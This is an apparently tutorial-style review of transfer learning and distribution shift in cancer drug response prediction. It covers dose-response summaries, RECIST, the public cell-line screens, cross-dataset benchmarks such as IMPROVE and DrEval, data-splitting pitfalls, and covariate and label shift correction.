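# Transfer learning and domain adaptation for biomedical prediction models under distribution shift

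## Predicting drug response, and the ways to transfer a model

Transfer learning means using what a model learned on one dataset or task to improve its predictions on another. Biomedical researchers need it because a model with high accuracy on held-out samples from its training dataset (within-dataset accuracy) usually has lower accuracy on data from another laboratory, hospital or biological system (cross-dataset accuracy). The dataset or population a model learns from is the source, and the one it must work on is the target. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The difference can be in the inputs, in how common each outcome is, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Out-of-distribution error is a model's error on target data that differ from its training data in this way.

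The imbalance between source and target data is acute for cancer drug response. Laboratories have tested hundreds of drugs on hundreds of cancer cell lines, which are tumour-derived cells that keep dividing in a dish, but there is very little data from patients, who are the target.

### The prediction task

Patients with the same type of tumour often respond differently to the same drug. Sometimes one genetic alteration explains much of the difference. Okyere, Bravo-Merodio and colleagues (2025) give HER2-targeted therapy for breast cancer and BRAF inhibitors for melanoma as examples in *Drug response in the era of precision medicine*. Drug response models try to predict response from a tumour's whole molecular profile, so nobody has to name the relevant marker beforehand.

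In *Deep learning methods for drug response prediction in cancer*, Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2023) write the task as r = f(d, c), where d describes the drug, c describes the cancer sample, and r is the strength of the response. The description of the cancer is usually its gene expression, a measure of how much RNA the cells make from each gene. About 90% of the neural-network models in that review used it, alone or with mutations and other measurements. In *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026) scrambled one input at a time in two models and retrained them. Accuracy fell considerably when they scrambled gene expression or the drug's structure, but changed little when they scrambled mutations, gene copy numbers or DNA methylation, so the common use of gene expression looks justified.

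The drug is also represented as numbers, often as a fingerprint, a string of 512 or more yes/no digits that each mark whether the molecule contains a certain substructure. Some models instead take no drug input and learn a separate function, r = f_D(c), for each drug. Each function can be trained only on samples that received its drug, which is a serious limitation with 27 patients but a minor one with several hundred cell lines.

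A neural network first converts its input into a shorter vector, called a representation, and its last layers predict from that vector. Many transfer methods are designed to give a cell line and a tumour similar representations when their biology is similar.

### How laboratories measure response in cell lines

A laboratory exposes a cell line to a drug at several concentrations and measures at each one what fraction of the cells survives, compared with untreated cells. It then fits an S-shaped curve through the points. A common three-parameter version is

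V(x) = E + (1 − E) / (1 + (x/C)^h)

where x is the dose, V the surviving fraction, E the fraction that survives even at very high doses, C the dose at the midpoint of the fall, and h its steepness. Models need a single number to predict, so researchers summarise the curve.

The more popular summary is the IC50, the half-maximal inhibitory concentration, whose definition varies slightly between papers. Partin and Brettin's review defines it as C, the dose at which the drug reaches half of its own maximal effect. *Foundation models and deep learning for cancer drug response prediction* (Sada Del Real, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the dose that inhibits growth by 50%. The two definitions agree when a high enough dose kills all the cells (E = 0). If a drug never kills more than 40% of the cells, only the first IC50 exists.

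The other summary is the area under the dose-response curve, or AUC. Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models*, compute it between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴ molar and scale it to run from 0 to 1, so that a lower value means a stronger response. With dose on a logarithmic scale, that is the average surviving fraction over the six powers of ten:

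AUC = (1/6) ∫ V(10^u) du, with u from −10 to −4.

An idealised drug with E = 0 and h = 1 has an AUC of 0.50 if its midpoint C is 0.1 micromolar. If the drug is ten times weaker, with C at 1 micromolar, the AUC is 0.67.

An average over doses depends heavily on the dose range. Suppose one laboratory tests that weaker drug from 0.001 to 10 micromolar and another from 0.1 to 100, and each averages over its own range. The first gets 0.74 and the second 0.35, for the same drug and the same cells. A laboratory measuring an IC50 has to extrapolate when the true value lies outside the doses it tested, and Sada Del Real and colleagues consider such extrapolations unreliable. They recommend that every laboratory use the range in the benchmark above, 100 picomolar to 100 micromolar.

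Neither number measures what the drug does to healthy tissue. A very toxic compound scores well against almost any cell line.

### How doctors measure response in patients

Nobody can fit a dose-response curve to a patient. Doctors instead scan the tumours and apply a standard called RECIST (Response Evaluation Criteria in Solid Tumours). Under the current version, as EORTC's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors* set it out, the radiologist picks up to five lesions, at most two in any organ, and adds up their diameters. In phase II trials a scan every six to eight weeks is reasonable. The sum then falls into one of four categories:

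| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Complete response | All the measured lesions disappear |
| Partial response | The sum falls by at least 30% from its starting value |
| Progressive disease | The sum rises by at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, from its lowest value so far, or new lesions appear |
| Stable disease | Neither of the last two |

Modellers usually reduce the four response categories to two, counting complete and partial response as sensitive and the rest as resistant. A patient whose tumours shrank by 28% therefore gets the same label as one whose tumours doubled. Cell-line researchers often set a similar threshold on IC50 or AUC, so both datasets end up with the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", although the cell-line labels are based on cells dying in a dish and the patient labels on changes in tumour diameter on a scan.

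### Between the dish and the patient

Several laboratory systems are intermediate between cell lines and patients. Cell lines are cheap and easy to grow, but they can become different from the tumour they came from, and they lack the surrounding tissue that a tumour interacts with. Patient-derived cells were taken from a tumour more recently. Organoids are small three-dimensional cultures that keep some of a tumour's structure. A patient-derived xenograft is a piece of human tumour growing in a mouse. Researchers can measure its volume during treatment, often with calipers, and sort the results into categories like those of RECIST. Firoozbakht, Yousefi and Schwikowski (2021), in *An overview of machine learning methods for monotherapy drug response prediction*, report that researchers consider organoids and xenografts better models of clinical outcomes than cell lines. Both cost more, though,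 and xenograft mice lack a human immune system, which makes it hard to test drugs that work through the immune system.

Data also become scarcer from cell lines to xenografts to patients. In the dataset tables of *Super.FELT*, a model that learns from several kinds of molecular data at once, the average drug has data from 776 cell lines in one large screen, 31 xenografts in the main xenograft collection, and 27 patients.

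### The datasets

Most of the cell-line data discussed here come from five public screens. The counts below come from Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues, who refitted every dose-response curve the same way and dropped the drug and cell-line pairs whose curves fitted badly. The last column gives the viability assay, the chemical test that estimates how many cells are alive.

| Dataset | Drugs | Cell lines | Responses | Viability assay |
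|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRPv2 (Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal) | 494 | 720 | 286,665 | CellTiter-Glo |
| GDSCv1 (Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer) | 294 | 546 | 171,940 | Resazurin or Syto60 |
| GDSCv2 (the same project's later screen) | 168 | 470 | 114,644 | CellTiter-Glo |
| CCLE (Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia) | 24 | 411 | 9,519 | CellTiter-Glo |
| gCSI (Genentech Cell Line Screening Initiative) | 16 | 312 | 4,941 | CellTiter-Glo |

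Other papers report different totals for the same screens because each team filters the data differently. Bernett and colleagues count about 400,000 curves in CTRPv2, from 886 cell lines and 545 compounds.

CTRPv2 has 58 times as many responses as gCSI but only a little over twice as many cell lines. For a model meant for new patients, the number of cell lines matters more, because the model has to generalise to new cancers. For that purpose, CTRPv2 has 720 examples, each tested with several hundred drugs. Bernett and colleagues use the term pseudoreplication for treating these repeated measurements as independent samples. They argue that it encourages developers to build networks with millions of parameters on a few hundred biological examples.

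The five screens also overlap. Genentech built gCSI by re-testing 410 cell lines and 16 drugs common to CCLE and GDSC, after several studies had found that the two older datasets disagreed. The benchmark also takes its gene expression for all five screens from one repository, DepMap, so a given cell line has the same expression profile in every screen. Moving a model from CTRPv2 to CCLE in this benchmark changes the drugs, the selection of cell lines and the response measurements, but not the source of the expression data. This shift is mild compared with moving to a patient, but it still reduces accuracy. In the preprint of the same benchmark, Partin, Vasanthakumari and colleagues (2025) report that a neural network called UNO, trained on CTRPv2, scored an R² of 0.841 on held-out CTRPv2 responses and 0.631 on CCLE.

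### Why patient labels are so few

The main source of patient data is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a programme of two US institutes that began in 2006. According to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*, it characterised over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples across 33 cancer types. Firoozbakht and colleagues count over 11,000 patients. That is a lot of patients for gene expression, but TCGA has much less data on drug response, because the programme set out to describe tumours and did not assign drugs to patients to test them.

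The number of patients falls quickly when a modeller needs usable drug-response outcomes. *Genome‐wide prediction of synthetic rescue mediators of resistance to targeted and immunotherapy* uses 3,872 TCGA patients with a recorded RECIST response. Many of them received several drugs together, so it is impossible to tell which drug caused the response, and some had chemotherapy before their tumour was removed. *The Clinical and Molecular Characterization of Gastric Cancer Patients in Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* excludes such cases from the TCGA data it uses to test a predictor, which leaves 2,182 patient-drug pairs from 1,029 patients and 130 drugs. The drug must also appear in the cell-line screen. *Tissue-guided LASSO for prediction of clinical drug response using preclinical samples* finds 531 tumours from patients who took any of 23 drugs shared with GDSC, compared with 979 cell lines. These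 papers use different filters, so the figures aren't stages of one procedure. Still, when a few hundred patients are spread over a couple of dozen drugs and 17 cancer types, very few remain for each combination of drug and cancer type.

More money would only partly solve the shortage of patient data. A cell line can be tested against 494 drugs, but a patient usually gets one treatment at a time, and the tumour has changed afterwards. Firoozbakht and colleagues call it ethically impossible to evaluate many drugs on each of many patients. Kowald, Barrantes and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer learning of clinical outcomes from preclinical molecular data*, add that data-protection rules make it hard for hospitals to share the outcomes they do have.

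### How researchers score a model

When the response is a number, predictions can be scored with R² or Pearson correlation. R² compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1, measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, so making every prediction too high by the same amount lowers R² but doesn't change the correlation.

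Two more metrics apply when the response is classed as sensitive or resistant. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen responder above a randomly chosen non-responder. Guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the patients the model picks out are responders as it finds more of the responders. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of responders in the sample, which makes AUPRC hard to compare between datasets. In the *Super.FELT* counts, 4 of 31 xenografts per drug and 13 of 27 patients are sensitive, so an AUPRC of 0.5 would be well above chance on the xenografts but close to chance on the patients. Many papers use "AUC" for both AUROC and the area under the dose-response curve; here it always means the latter.

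The best version of *DBDNMF*, a model trained on GDSC, reaches an AUROC of 0.69 and an AUPRC of 0.63 on 430 drug responses from 403 TCGA patients.

High scores on pooled cell-line data can be misleading. Drugs differ enormously in potency, so a model can score well by learning which drugs are strong and nothing about the cells. Bernett and colleagues found that predicting each drug's average log IC50, with no molecular data, gives an R² of 0.675 on CTRPv2. Sada Del Real and colleagues tested the SparseGO network on cell lines absent from its training data. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.83 over all drug and cell-line pairs, but averaged 0.34 within a single drug. The within-drug figure is the relevant one for a doctor deciding which patients should get a given drug.

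### What each approach needs from the target

In *Clinical drug response can be predicted using baseline gene expression levels*, Geeleher, Cox and Huang (2014) gave an early reason to think cell lines could inform treatment. They fitted models on a cell-line panel, made the cell-line and tumour data comparable, and applied the models to biopsies taken before treatment in three clinical trials. The predictions were as good as, or better than, gene signatures that other researchers had derived directly from clinical data. Bernett and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their CTRPv2 models lost even more accuracy on leukaemia samples from patients and on cells from breast-cancer xenografts than on other cell-line screens, though some still beat the averages on the xenografts.

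The approaches differ first of all in what they ask the target to supply.

| Approach | Data from the target | What the modeller does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | None | Trains on the source and applies the model unchanged | A CTRPv2 model applied directly to patients' leukaemia cells |
| Domain generalisation | None | Trains on several sources, looking for patterns that hold in all of them | A diagnostic model from several hospitals, meant for another one |
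| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Samples without outcomes | Trains on labelled source data while bringing source and target representations together | CODE-AE, TransDRP |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Some labelled samples | Trains on plentiful data, then continues on the scarce data of interest | DeepSADR |
| Few-shot adaptation | A handful of labelled samples | Adjusts a trained model with those few | *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* |
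| Target-only model | All the labelled samples there are | Ignores the source | A classifier trained on TCGA patients alone |

*PerturbRx* (2026) uses CODE-AE, TransDRP and DeepSADR as baselines for predicting patients' responses, and the descriptions here follow that paper. CODE-AE and TransDRP use adversarial training, which pushes the network towards representations from which a second network cannot tell cell lines and patients apart. DeepSADR trains on cell lines and then continues training on patients' recorded responses. *Sample-Efficient Adaptation of Drug-Response Models to Patient Tumors* (2026) aims to reduce the number of labelled patients needed for adaptation, rather than to get top scores on cell lines.

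The source-only and target-only models serve mainly as baselines. Negative transfer occurs when a method that uses the source, or adapts to the target, has a higher target error than the modeller would have had without it.

Much of the appeal of unsupervised adaptation is that it can use expression profiles from thousands of TCGA tumours, whereas fine-tuning for a single drug may have only 27 patients to work with. But according to Kowald and colleagues, the target data can be unlabelled only if the source and target share the same prediction task. If the tasks differ, the modeller needs at least a few labelled target samples to relate what the model learned from the source to the target's outcomes. Kowald and colleagues count predicting an IC50 in cell lines and predicting a yes-or-no response in patients as different tasks. A modeller can treat them as one task by giving both outcomes the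 same two labels, but whether they are one task depends on how well cell death in a dish corresponds to tumour shrinkage on a scan.

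## How much accuracy is lost between datasets

Testing a model on held-out samples from the screen it was trained on does not show how accurate it would be on other screens. To measure that, researchers can train the same model on each of several datasets and test it on all the others. In 2025 Partin and colleagues did this with six models and the five cell-line screens described above, for IMPROVE, a US government project that compares drug-response models. Five of the models were neural networks, including UNO, which takes gene expression and a numerical description of the drug as input. The sixth, LGBM, adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The version of the study published in 2026 has a seventh model, a neural network called DeepTTC.

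The study made ten random splits of the responses in each screen, with 80% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing. This gave 50 trained copies of every model, ten for each screen.

### Two ways to state the loss

The results for one model fill a five-by-five matrix G, with a row for each source and a column for each target. The entry g[s,t] is the average R² on target t of the ten copies trained on source s. On the diagonal, where source and target are the same screen, the test data are the held-out 10%. Everywhere else they are the whole target screen. Dividing each entry by the diagonal entry in its row gives the normalised score:

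g_n[s,t] = g[s,t] / g[s,s]

The last two columns of the table show the loss for three of UNO's transfers, as the normalised score and as the gap between the transferred model and a target-only model. The target-only model here is UNO trained on the target screen.

| Source → target | R² on source | R² on target | R² of target-only model | Normalised score | Loss against target-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
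| CTRPv2 → CCLE | 0.841 | 0.631 | 0.796 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| CTRPv2 → gCSI | 0.841 | 0.44 | 0.774 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| gCSI → CTRPv2 | 0.774 | −1.41 | 0.841 | −1.82 | 2.25 |

In the first row, UNO trained on CTRPv2 keeps 75% of its score when tested on CCLE, a drop of 0.210. A UNO trained on CCLE reaches only 0.796 there, so 0.045 of the drop would remain even if the CTRPv2 model matched that score. The other 0.165 comes from training on CTRPv2 instead of CCLE.

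The two measures differ because the normalised score compares results on two different test sets, and some screens are harder to predict than others. UNO trained and tested on GDSCv1 has an R² of 0.738. A model trained on CTRPv2 that matched this on GDSCv1 would be as accurate as the target-only model, yet its normalised score would be 0.88. Partin and colleagues chose R² because it doesn't depend on the scale of the measurements, but it does depend on how much the target's responses vary. If a model's typical error is 0.1 on the AUC scale, its R² is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75 when the responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.56 when the standard deviation is 0.15.

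The loss relative to a target-only model is closer to what a modeller wants to know, but it depends on the amount of labelled target data. CCLE has about 7,600 training responses, enough for a decent model. For a drug with 27 patients, the target-only model may be so poor that even a useless transferred model beats it.

A weak model can also get a good normalised score, because the score doesn't measure how accurate the model was on its source. A model that scores 0.40 on its source and 0.36 on the target keeps 90% of its accuracy, more than UNO keeps, but is much less accurate than UNO on the target. The published example is tCNNS, an older network that takes mutations and gene copy numbers instead of gene expression. Trained on GDSCv1, it has an R² of only 0.57 on held-out responses but an average normalised score of 0.86 on the other four screens, compared with 0.49 for LGBM. Partin and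 colleagues attribute this to its low accuracy on the source. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the two tCNNS figures gives an average R² of 0.49 on the other screens, higher than LGBM's 0.34 from the same source.

### Why CTRPv2 is the best source

Models trained on CTRPv2 transferred best. Models trained on gCSI or CCLE mostly had R² values near or below zero on the other screens.

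CTRPv2 is the largest screen, but size may not be what matters most. For every source and target, Partin and colleagues computed the drug coverage, which is the share of the target's drugs that also appear in the source:

C_D(s,t) = |D_s ∩ D_t| / |D_t|

CTRPv2 covers 12 of gCSI's 16 drugs (75%), but gCSI covers only those 12 of CTRPv2's 494 (about 2%), and UNO's R² falls to −1.41 in the transfer from gCSI to CTRPv2. Across all twenty transfers between different screens, UNO's R² has a rank correlation of 0.95 with drug coverage and 0.83 with cell line coverage. For the other models, the correlations are 0.84 to 0.95 for drugs and 0.75 to 0.83 for cell lines.

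These correlations can't isolate the effect of drug coverage, because the twenty transfers among five screens aren't independent and larger screens have more cell lines and responses as well as more drugs. Laboratories also used different chemical assays to measure response, which adds to the loss of accuracy for some pairs of screens.

Even so, the strong link with drug coverage is odd. These models are meant to predict how different cancers respond, so one would expect coverage of the cancers to matter more. The link makes sense if most of a model's accuracy comes from memorizing how strong each drug is.

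### Simpson's paradox

Bernett and colleagues tested this idea with DrEval, a benchmark that compares published models with very simple ones. As reported above, predicting each drug's average log IC50 already gives an R² of 0.675 on CTRPv2. Their best simple predictor also uses the average for each cell line, because some cell lines are sensitive to nearly everything. For cell line i and drug j it predicts

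ŷ_ij = μ_i + μ_j − μ

where μ_i is the cell line's average over all drugs, μ_j the drug's average over all cell lines, and μ the average of everything. If the overall average is 2, the drug's average is −1 and the cell line's is 2.5, the prediction is −0.5. This mean-effects baseline uses no genes and no chemistry, and its R² is 0.736. The cell-line averages alone give 0.060, so nearly all of its accuracy comes from the drugs.

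The misleading pooled scores described earlier are a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the individual groups. The made-up example below has two drugs and three cell lines, with responses given as log IC50, so a lower number means a more sensitive cell line.

| | Cell line 1 | Cell line 2 | Cell line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, measured | −4 | −3 | −2 |
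| Drug A, predicted | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Drug B, measured | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Drug B, predicted | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For each drug, the model ranks the cell lines exactly backwards, so the correlation within each drug is −1. But across all six responses the correlation is 0.86 and R² is 0.72, because the model has learned that drug A is much stronger than drug B. Predicting −3 for every cell line with drug A and 3 for every cell line with drug B gives an R² of 0.93.

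Bernett and colleagues correct for this with a normalised R², which they compute after subtracting the baseline's prediction from both the measured and the predicted values. In the example, subtracting each drug's average leaves measured values of −1, 0 and 1 and predictions of 1, 0 and −1 for each drug, which gives a normalised R² of −3. This measure is unrelated to the normalised score in the IMPROVE matrix.

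Real models are less extreme than the invented one. DIPK, a large neural network that was among the best in DrEval, has a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured responses over all drug and cell line pairs in CTRPv2. The correlation is 0.56 within a single drug but 0.89 within a single cell line, because the task there is mostly to tell strong drugs from weak ones.

### Four ways to hold out data

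All these scores also depend on which responses the developer holds out for testing. DrEval uses four kinds of split, each simulating a different use of the model.

| Split by | What the test set contains | Use it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | New combinations of cell lines and drugs that each appear in training | Filling gaps in a screen |
| Cell line | Cell lines absent from training | Choosing a drug for a new patient |
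| Tissue | Cancers from tissues absent from training | Trying an existing drug on another type of cancer |
| Drug | Drugs absent from training | Judging a newly designed compound |

The IMPROVE benchmark splits its data by cell line-drug pair, the easiest of the four ways to split. Its within-dataset scores therefore measure performance on cell lines and drugs that were also in the training data, which Partin and colleagues list as one of the study's limitations.

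For a new patient, the relevant split is by cell line. The baseline then has no average for the test cell line, so it uses the drug's average. DIPK explained 11% of the variation that remains after subtracting this average, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 19%. No model beat the random forest. If drug averages explain about 67% of all the variation, explaining 19% of the rest raises the overall R² by about 0.06, which is roughly all that the gene expression of hundreds of cell lines contributes in this setting.

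On the harder tissue split, every model explained less than 8% of the remaining variation, and the random forest's correlation, after subtracting the baseline, fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Part of what it had learned about cell lines was apparently which tissue they came from. For unseen drugs, R² was close to zero and no model was significantly better than the baseline. This explains much of the very poor result in the gCSI row above, where 98% of the target's drugs were new to the model.

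The variation left after subtracting averages includes measurement noise, which no model can predict, so 19% of that variation is a larger share of the predictable part. Bernett and colleagues also acknowledge that they searched only a small grid of settings for each model, which may have limited the neural networks more than the random forest.

*The specification game* used 172,114 IC50 values from GDSC, covering 948 cell lines and 223 drugs. When the data were split by pairs of cell line and drug, the pooled correlation reached 0.93. The model scored about as well with no molecular data on the cell lines as it did with their gene expression and protein levels. Under this split, every cell line also appears in training, so the model can learn how sensitive it tends to be from its responses to other drugs. The paper also shows that IC50 values depend heavily on the highest dose tested, so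 a model can score well by learning the dose ranges. The paper recommends the area under the curve instead.

Tran and Klau (2025), in *Drug response prediction*, took a small neural network trained on GDSCv2 and replaced each cell line's genetic profile with a code that only identifies the cell line. With a split by drug–cell line pair, the typical error rose from 0.930 to 0.970 on the log IC50 scale, so the molecular profile had reduced the error by about 4%. They then replaced drug structures with identifying codes in TGSA, a much more elaborate network, and the error fell very slightly, from 0.937 to 0.935.

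Tran and Klau also suggest that inconsistent measurements may keep the models from doing much better. In GDSCv2, IC50 values from repeats of the same experiment had an average correlation of only 0.56, and AUC values 0.47. They conclude that better data should come before new methods.

### What this means for the gap

Part of a model's accuracy on its own screen comes not from knowledge of cancer biology but from averages for drugs and cell lines, only some of which carry over to another laboratory. So UNO's scores of 0.841 on CTRPv2 and 0.631 on CCLE don't measure how much biology it learned or how much of that carried over.

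These studies don't show exactly how much of the 0.841 comes from drug averages. Subtracting the baseline's 0.736 would be meaningless, because UNO predicts AUC while the baseline predicts log IC50, and the two benchmarks filter CTRPv2 differently. But the dependence on drug coverage suggests that drug averages matter a great deal in the IMPROVE results too.

A drop in R² between screens may also have little effect on predicting which patients would respond to a drug, since a constant difference between two laboratories lowers R² but not the correlation within each drug. A transfer method could recover the lost R² just by learning the new laboratory's drug averages, without getting any better at predicting which patients would respond, so a fair test of such a method needs controls.

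The size of the gap also depends on how the data are split. Zhu, Marlor and colleagues (2026), in *PDO Drug Screening Data for Evaluating and Training AI Drug Response Prediction*, trained six models on the five screens pooled together. The average R² on held-out cell-line data was 0.77 when the data were split by pair and 0.68 when they were split by cell line. On a new set of tumour organoids, R² was 0.25 with either split, so the loss was 0.52 for the pair split and 0.43 for the cell-line split. The difference of 0.09 is accuracy the models lose on unfamiliar cells within their original dataset.

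Cross-dataset scores can also overstate how well a model generalizes. The IMPROVE test on CCLE uses the whole screen, including cell lines and drugs that may have been in the CTRPv2 training data, and a cell line has the same expression profile in both datasets. The score of 0.631 therefore partly measures how well two laboratories' results agree for the same experiment. When DrEval splits by cell line, it excludes from its cross-dataset tests any cell line that was in the training data.

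### From cell lines to tumour samples

In DrEval, Bernett and colleagues trained models on CTRPv2 and tested them on other datasets. Accuracy was considerably lower on CCLE and on CTRPv1, an earlier screen from the same project, than within CTRPv2, although all three used the same molecular data for the cell lines and differed only in their response measurements. It was lower still on the two GDSC screens, where gene expression was measured with a different technology, and lowest on tumour cells taken from patients and xenografts. Random forests and gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, did best across screens. Bernett and colleagues suggest that averaging many trees may cancel out some of the noise peculiar to one study, or that simpler models have less capacity to fit that noise.

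Both of these last datasets record how tumour cells respond in a dish, so they are only an indirect measure of a patient's response. Zhu and colleagues tested organoids mostly from colorectal tumours, with some from head and neck cancers. They ran four screens and included two standard colorectal cell lines in three of them. The table gives the average R² of the six models, trained only on cell lines, with the data split by pair.

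| Organoid screen | Organoids | Drugs | R² on organoids | R² on the two cell lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPROVE 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| IMPROVE 2 | 5 | 40 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| IMPROVE 3 | 10 | 100 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| Pilot 1 | 47 | 37 | 0.07 | Not included |

In the second screen, the wells received uneven numbers of cells because the laboratory had not mixed the culture medium well enough. Even without that screen, the models lost most of their accuracy.

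Surprisingly, the last column shows that the models did about as well on the two cell lines as on the organoids in the first screen, and worse in the third. They should have done much better on the cell lines if the loss came mainly from the difference between organoids and cell lines. Two cell lines are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that a good part of the loss comes from moving to a new laboratory, whether it grows organoids or cell lines.

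Results also differ between the new screens. When the three IMPROVE screens tested the same drugs on the same cultures, the correlations in AUC between pairs of screens were 0.645, 0.547 and 0.371. A model that reproduced the first screen's results exactly would explain at most 42% (0.645²) of the variation in the third. Compared with that 42%, an R² of 0.24 is less of a failure than it looks next to 0.77.

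Accuracy on cell lines was also a poor guide to choosing a model. LGBM had the lowest score of the six models on held-out cell-line data, 0.73, but the highest on the organoids in the third screen and in Pilot 1. HiDRA, a neural network, scored 0.77 on the cell lines but 0.03 on the organoids of the first screen, where UNO scored 0.34.

An earlier test on xenografts avoided the problem of drug averages by treating each drug separately. Kurilov, Haibe-Kains and Brors (2020), in *Assessment of modelling strategies for drug response prediction in cell lines*, trained on gCSI and predicted tumour growth in four groups of xenografts: lung tumours treated with erlotinib, pancreatic tumours treated with gemcitabine, and breast and lung tumours treated with paclitaxel. Only the erlotinib predictions worked, with a correlation of about 0.5 between predicted response and tumour volume. That group had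 25 xenografts, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75. Predictions for the other three groups failed, whether the models had trained on all cell lines or only on those from the matching tissue.

Kurilov and colleagues suggest that erlotinib transferred because it acts on one protein, EGFR, while gemcitabine and paclitaxel block DNA synthesis and cell division, which many genes influence, but four drug and cancer groups are too few to establish this. Better performance on cell lines does not explain the transfer, because models for erlotinib in lung cancer had the lowest R² of the four groups within the cell lines, 0.06, against 0.14 for paclitaxel in breast cancer. Paclitaxel response in lung tumours was predictable when models were trained on xenografts. These models reached an R² of 0.46 for tumour volume, the highest of the four groups, although each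 test used only about seven tumours.

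## Three kinds of distribution shift

UNO's R² fell from 0.841 on CTRPv2 to 0.631 on CCLE, but these scores do not show how the two datasets differ. The kind of difference matters because every correction method assumes a particular kind and can make predictions worse when that assumption is wrong.

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as a tumour's gene expression, and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome, and it factors in two ways:

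P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

A prediction model is trained to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome for patients with a given input. P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome, such as the range of expression profiles among patients who respond.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Biomedical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The outcome probabilities for a given input | One hospital measures gene expression by RNA sequencing, another with microarrays |
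| Label shift | How common each outcome is | The range of inputs for a given outcome | Half the patients respond in one dataset and a tenth in another |
| Concept shift | The outcome probabilities for a given input | Possibly the inputs, which can look identical | Tissue around a tumour protects cancer cells that the drug kills in a dish |

Label shift and concept shift overlap. When the response rate falls, patients with a given profile usually become less likely to respond, so label shift also changes P(Y | X). A modeller who knows the new rate can calculate this change with Bayes' rule. The term concept shift is most useful for changes in P(Y | X) that the new rate cannot explain.

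### Changes in the inputs

RNA sequencing counts fragments of RNA, while a microarray measures how brightly labelled RNA glows after sticking to a grid of probes, so the two give different numbers for the same tumour. Researchers often class a change of instrument as covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does with scanners. Strictly, this is correct only once the numbers are on a common scale. Suppose a gene in one tumour reads 8 on a microarray and 3 by RNA sequencing, and a model trained on microarrays has learned that tumours above 6 respond. Given the sequencing reading, the model will predict that the tumour is resistant. The relation between tumour biology and response is the same for both instruments, but the relation between the reading and response is different.

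Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, avoid this confusion by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy. The image X is an imperfect measurement of Z. A new scanner changes P(X | Z), which they call acquisition shift. For gene expression, Z would be the true activity of the genes. Putting measurements from two technologies on one scale can undo the shift, unless one misses something that the other detects.

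A purer covariate shift occurs when the target has a different mix of patients, such as older patients or more of one tumour subtype. A model that has learned P(Y | X) correctly stays correct, but one too simple to fit every subtype will best fit those common in the source, which may be rare in the target. The usual remedy is to weight each source sample by P_target(x) / P_source(x) during training. If a subtype makes up 10% of the source and 40% of the target, its samples get a weight of 4 and all others 0.67. Weighting can't help with a subtype that the source lacks.

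### A different response rate

Suppose a test for drug response flags 80% of responders (sensitivity 0.8) and correctly clears 80% of non-responders (specificity 0.8). If half of 100 patients respond, it flags 40 responders and 10 non-responders, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who respond, is 40/50 = 0.80. If only a tenth respond, it flags 8 responders and 18 non-responders, and the positive predictive value falls to 8/26 = 0.31. Most of the patients it flags will then get a drug that doesn't work for them, even though the test's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

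A modeller can detect this without knowing any new patient's outcome, because the share of positive tests depends on the response rate r:

share positive = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

With 26 positive tests in 100 patients, 0.26 = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r), so the response rate r is 0.06/0.6 = 0.10. The overall odds of response have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so the modeller can correct each patient's prediction by dividing the predicted odds by nine. A predicted probability of 0.8, or odds of 4:1, becomes 0.31.

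The calculation needs sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the target as in the source. Label shift guarantees this, because if responders have the same range of profiles in both populations, the same share of them will test positive. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove the result for any number of outcome classes. They put the source results in a matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of samples with prediction i and true outcome j, and solve

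C w = q

where q holds the share of target samples with each prediction, and w the ratio of each outcome's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. In the example the rows of C are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), q is (0.26, 0.74), and the solution is w = (0.2, 1.8). Every outcome in the target must also occur in the source, and C must be invertible. For a yes-or-no test, that only rules out a test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, like a coin toss. The predictor can otherwise be biased or inaccurate. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966. A second family of methods, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with this one, estimates w by maximum likelihood from the predicted probabilities.

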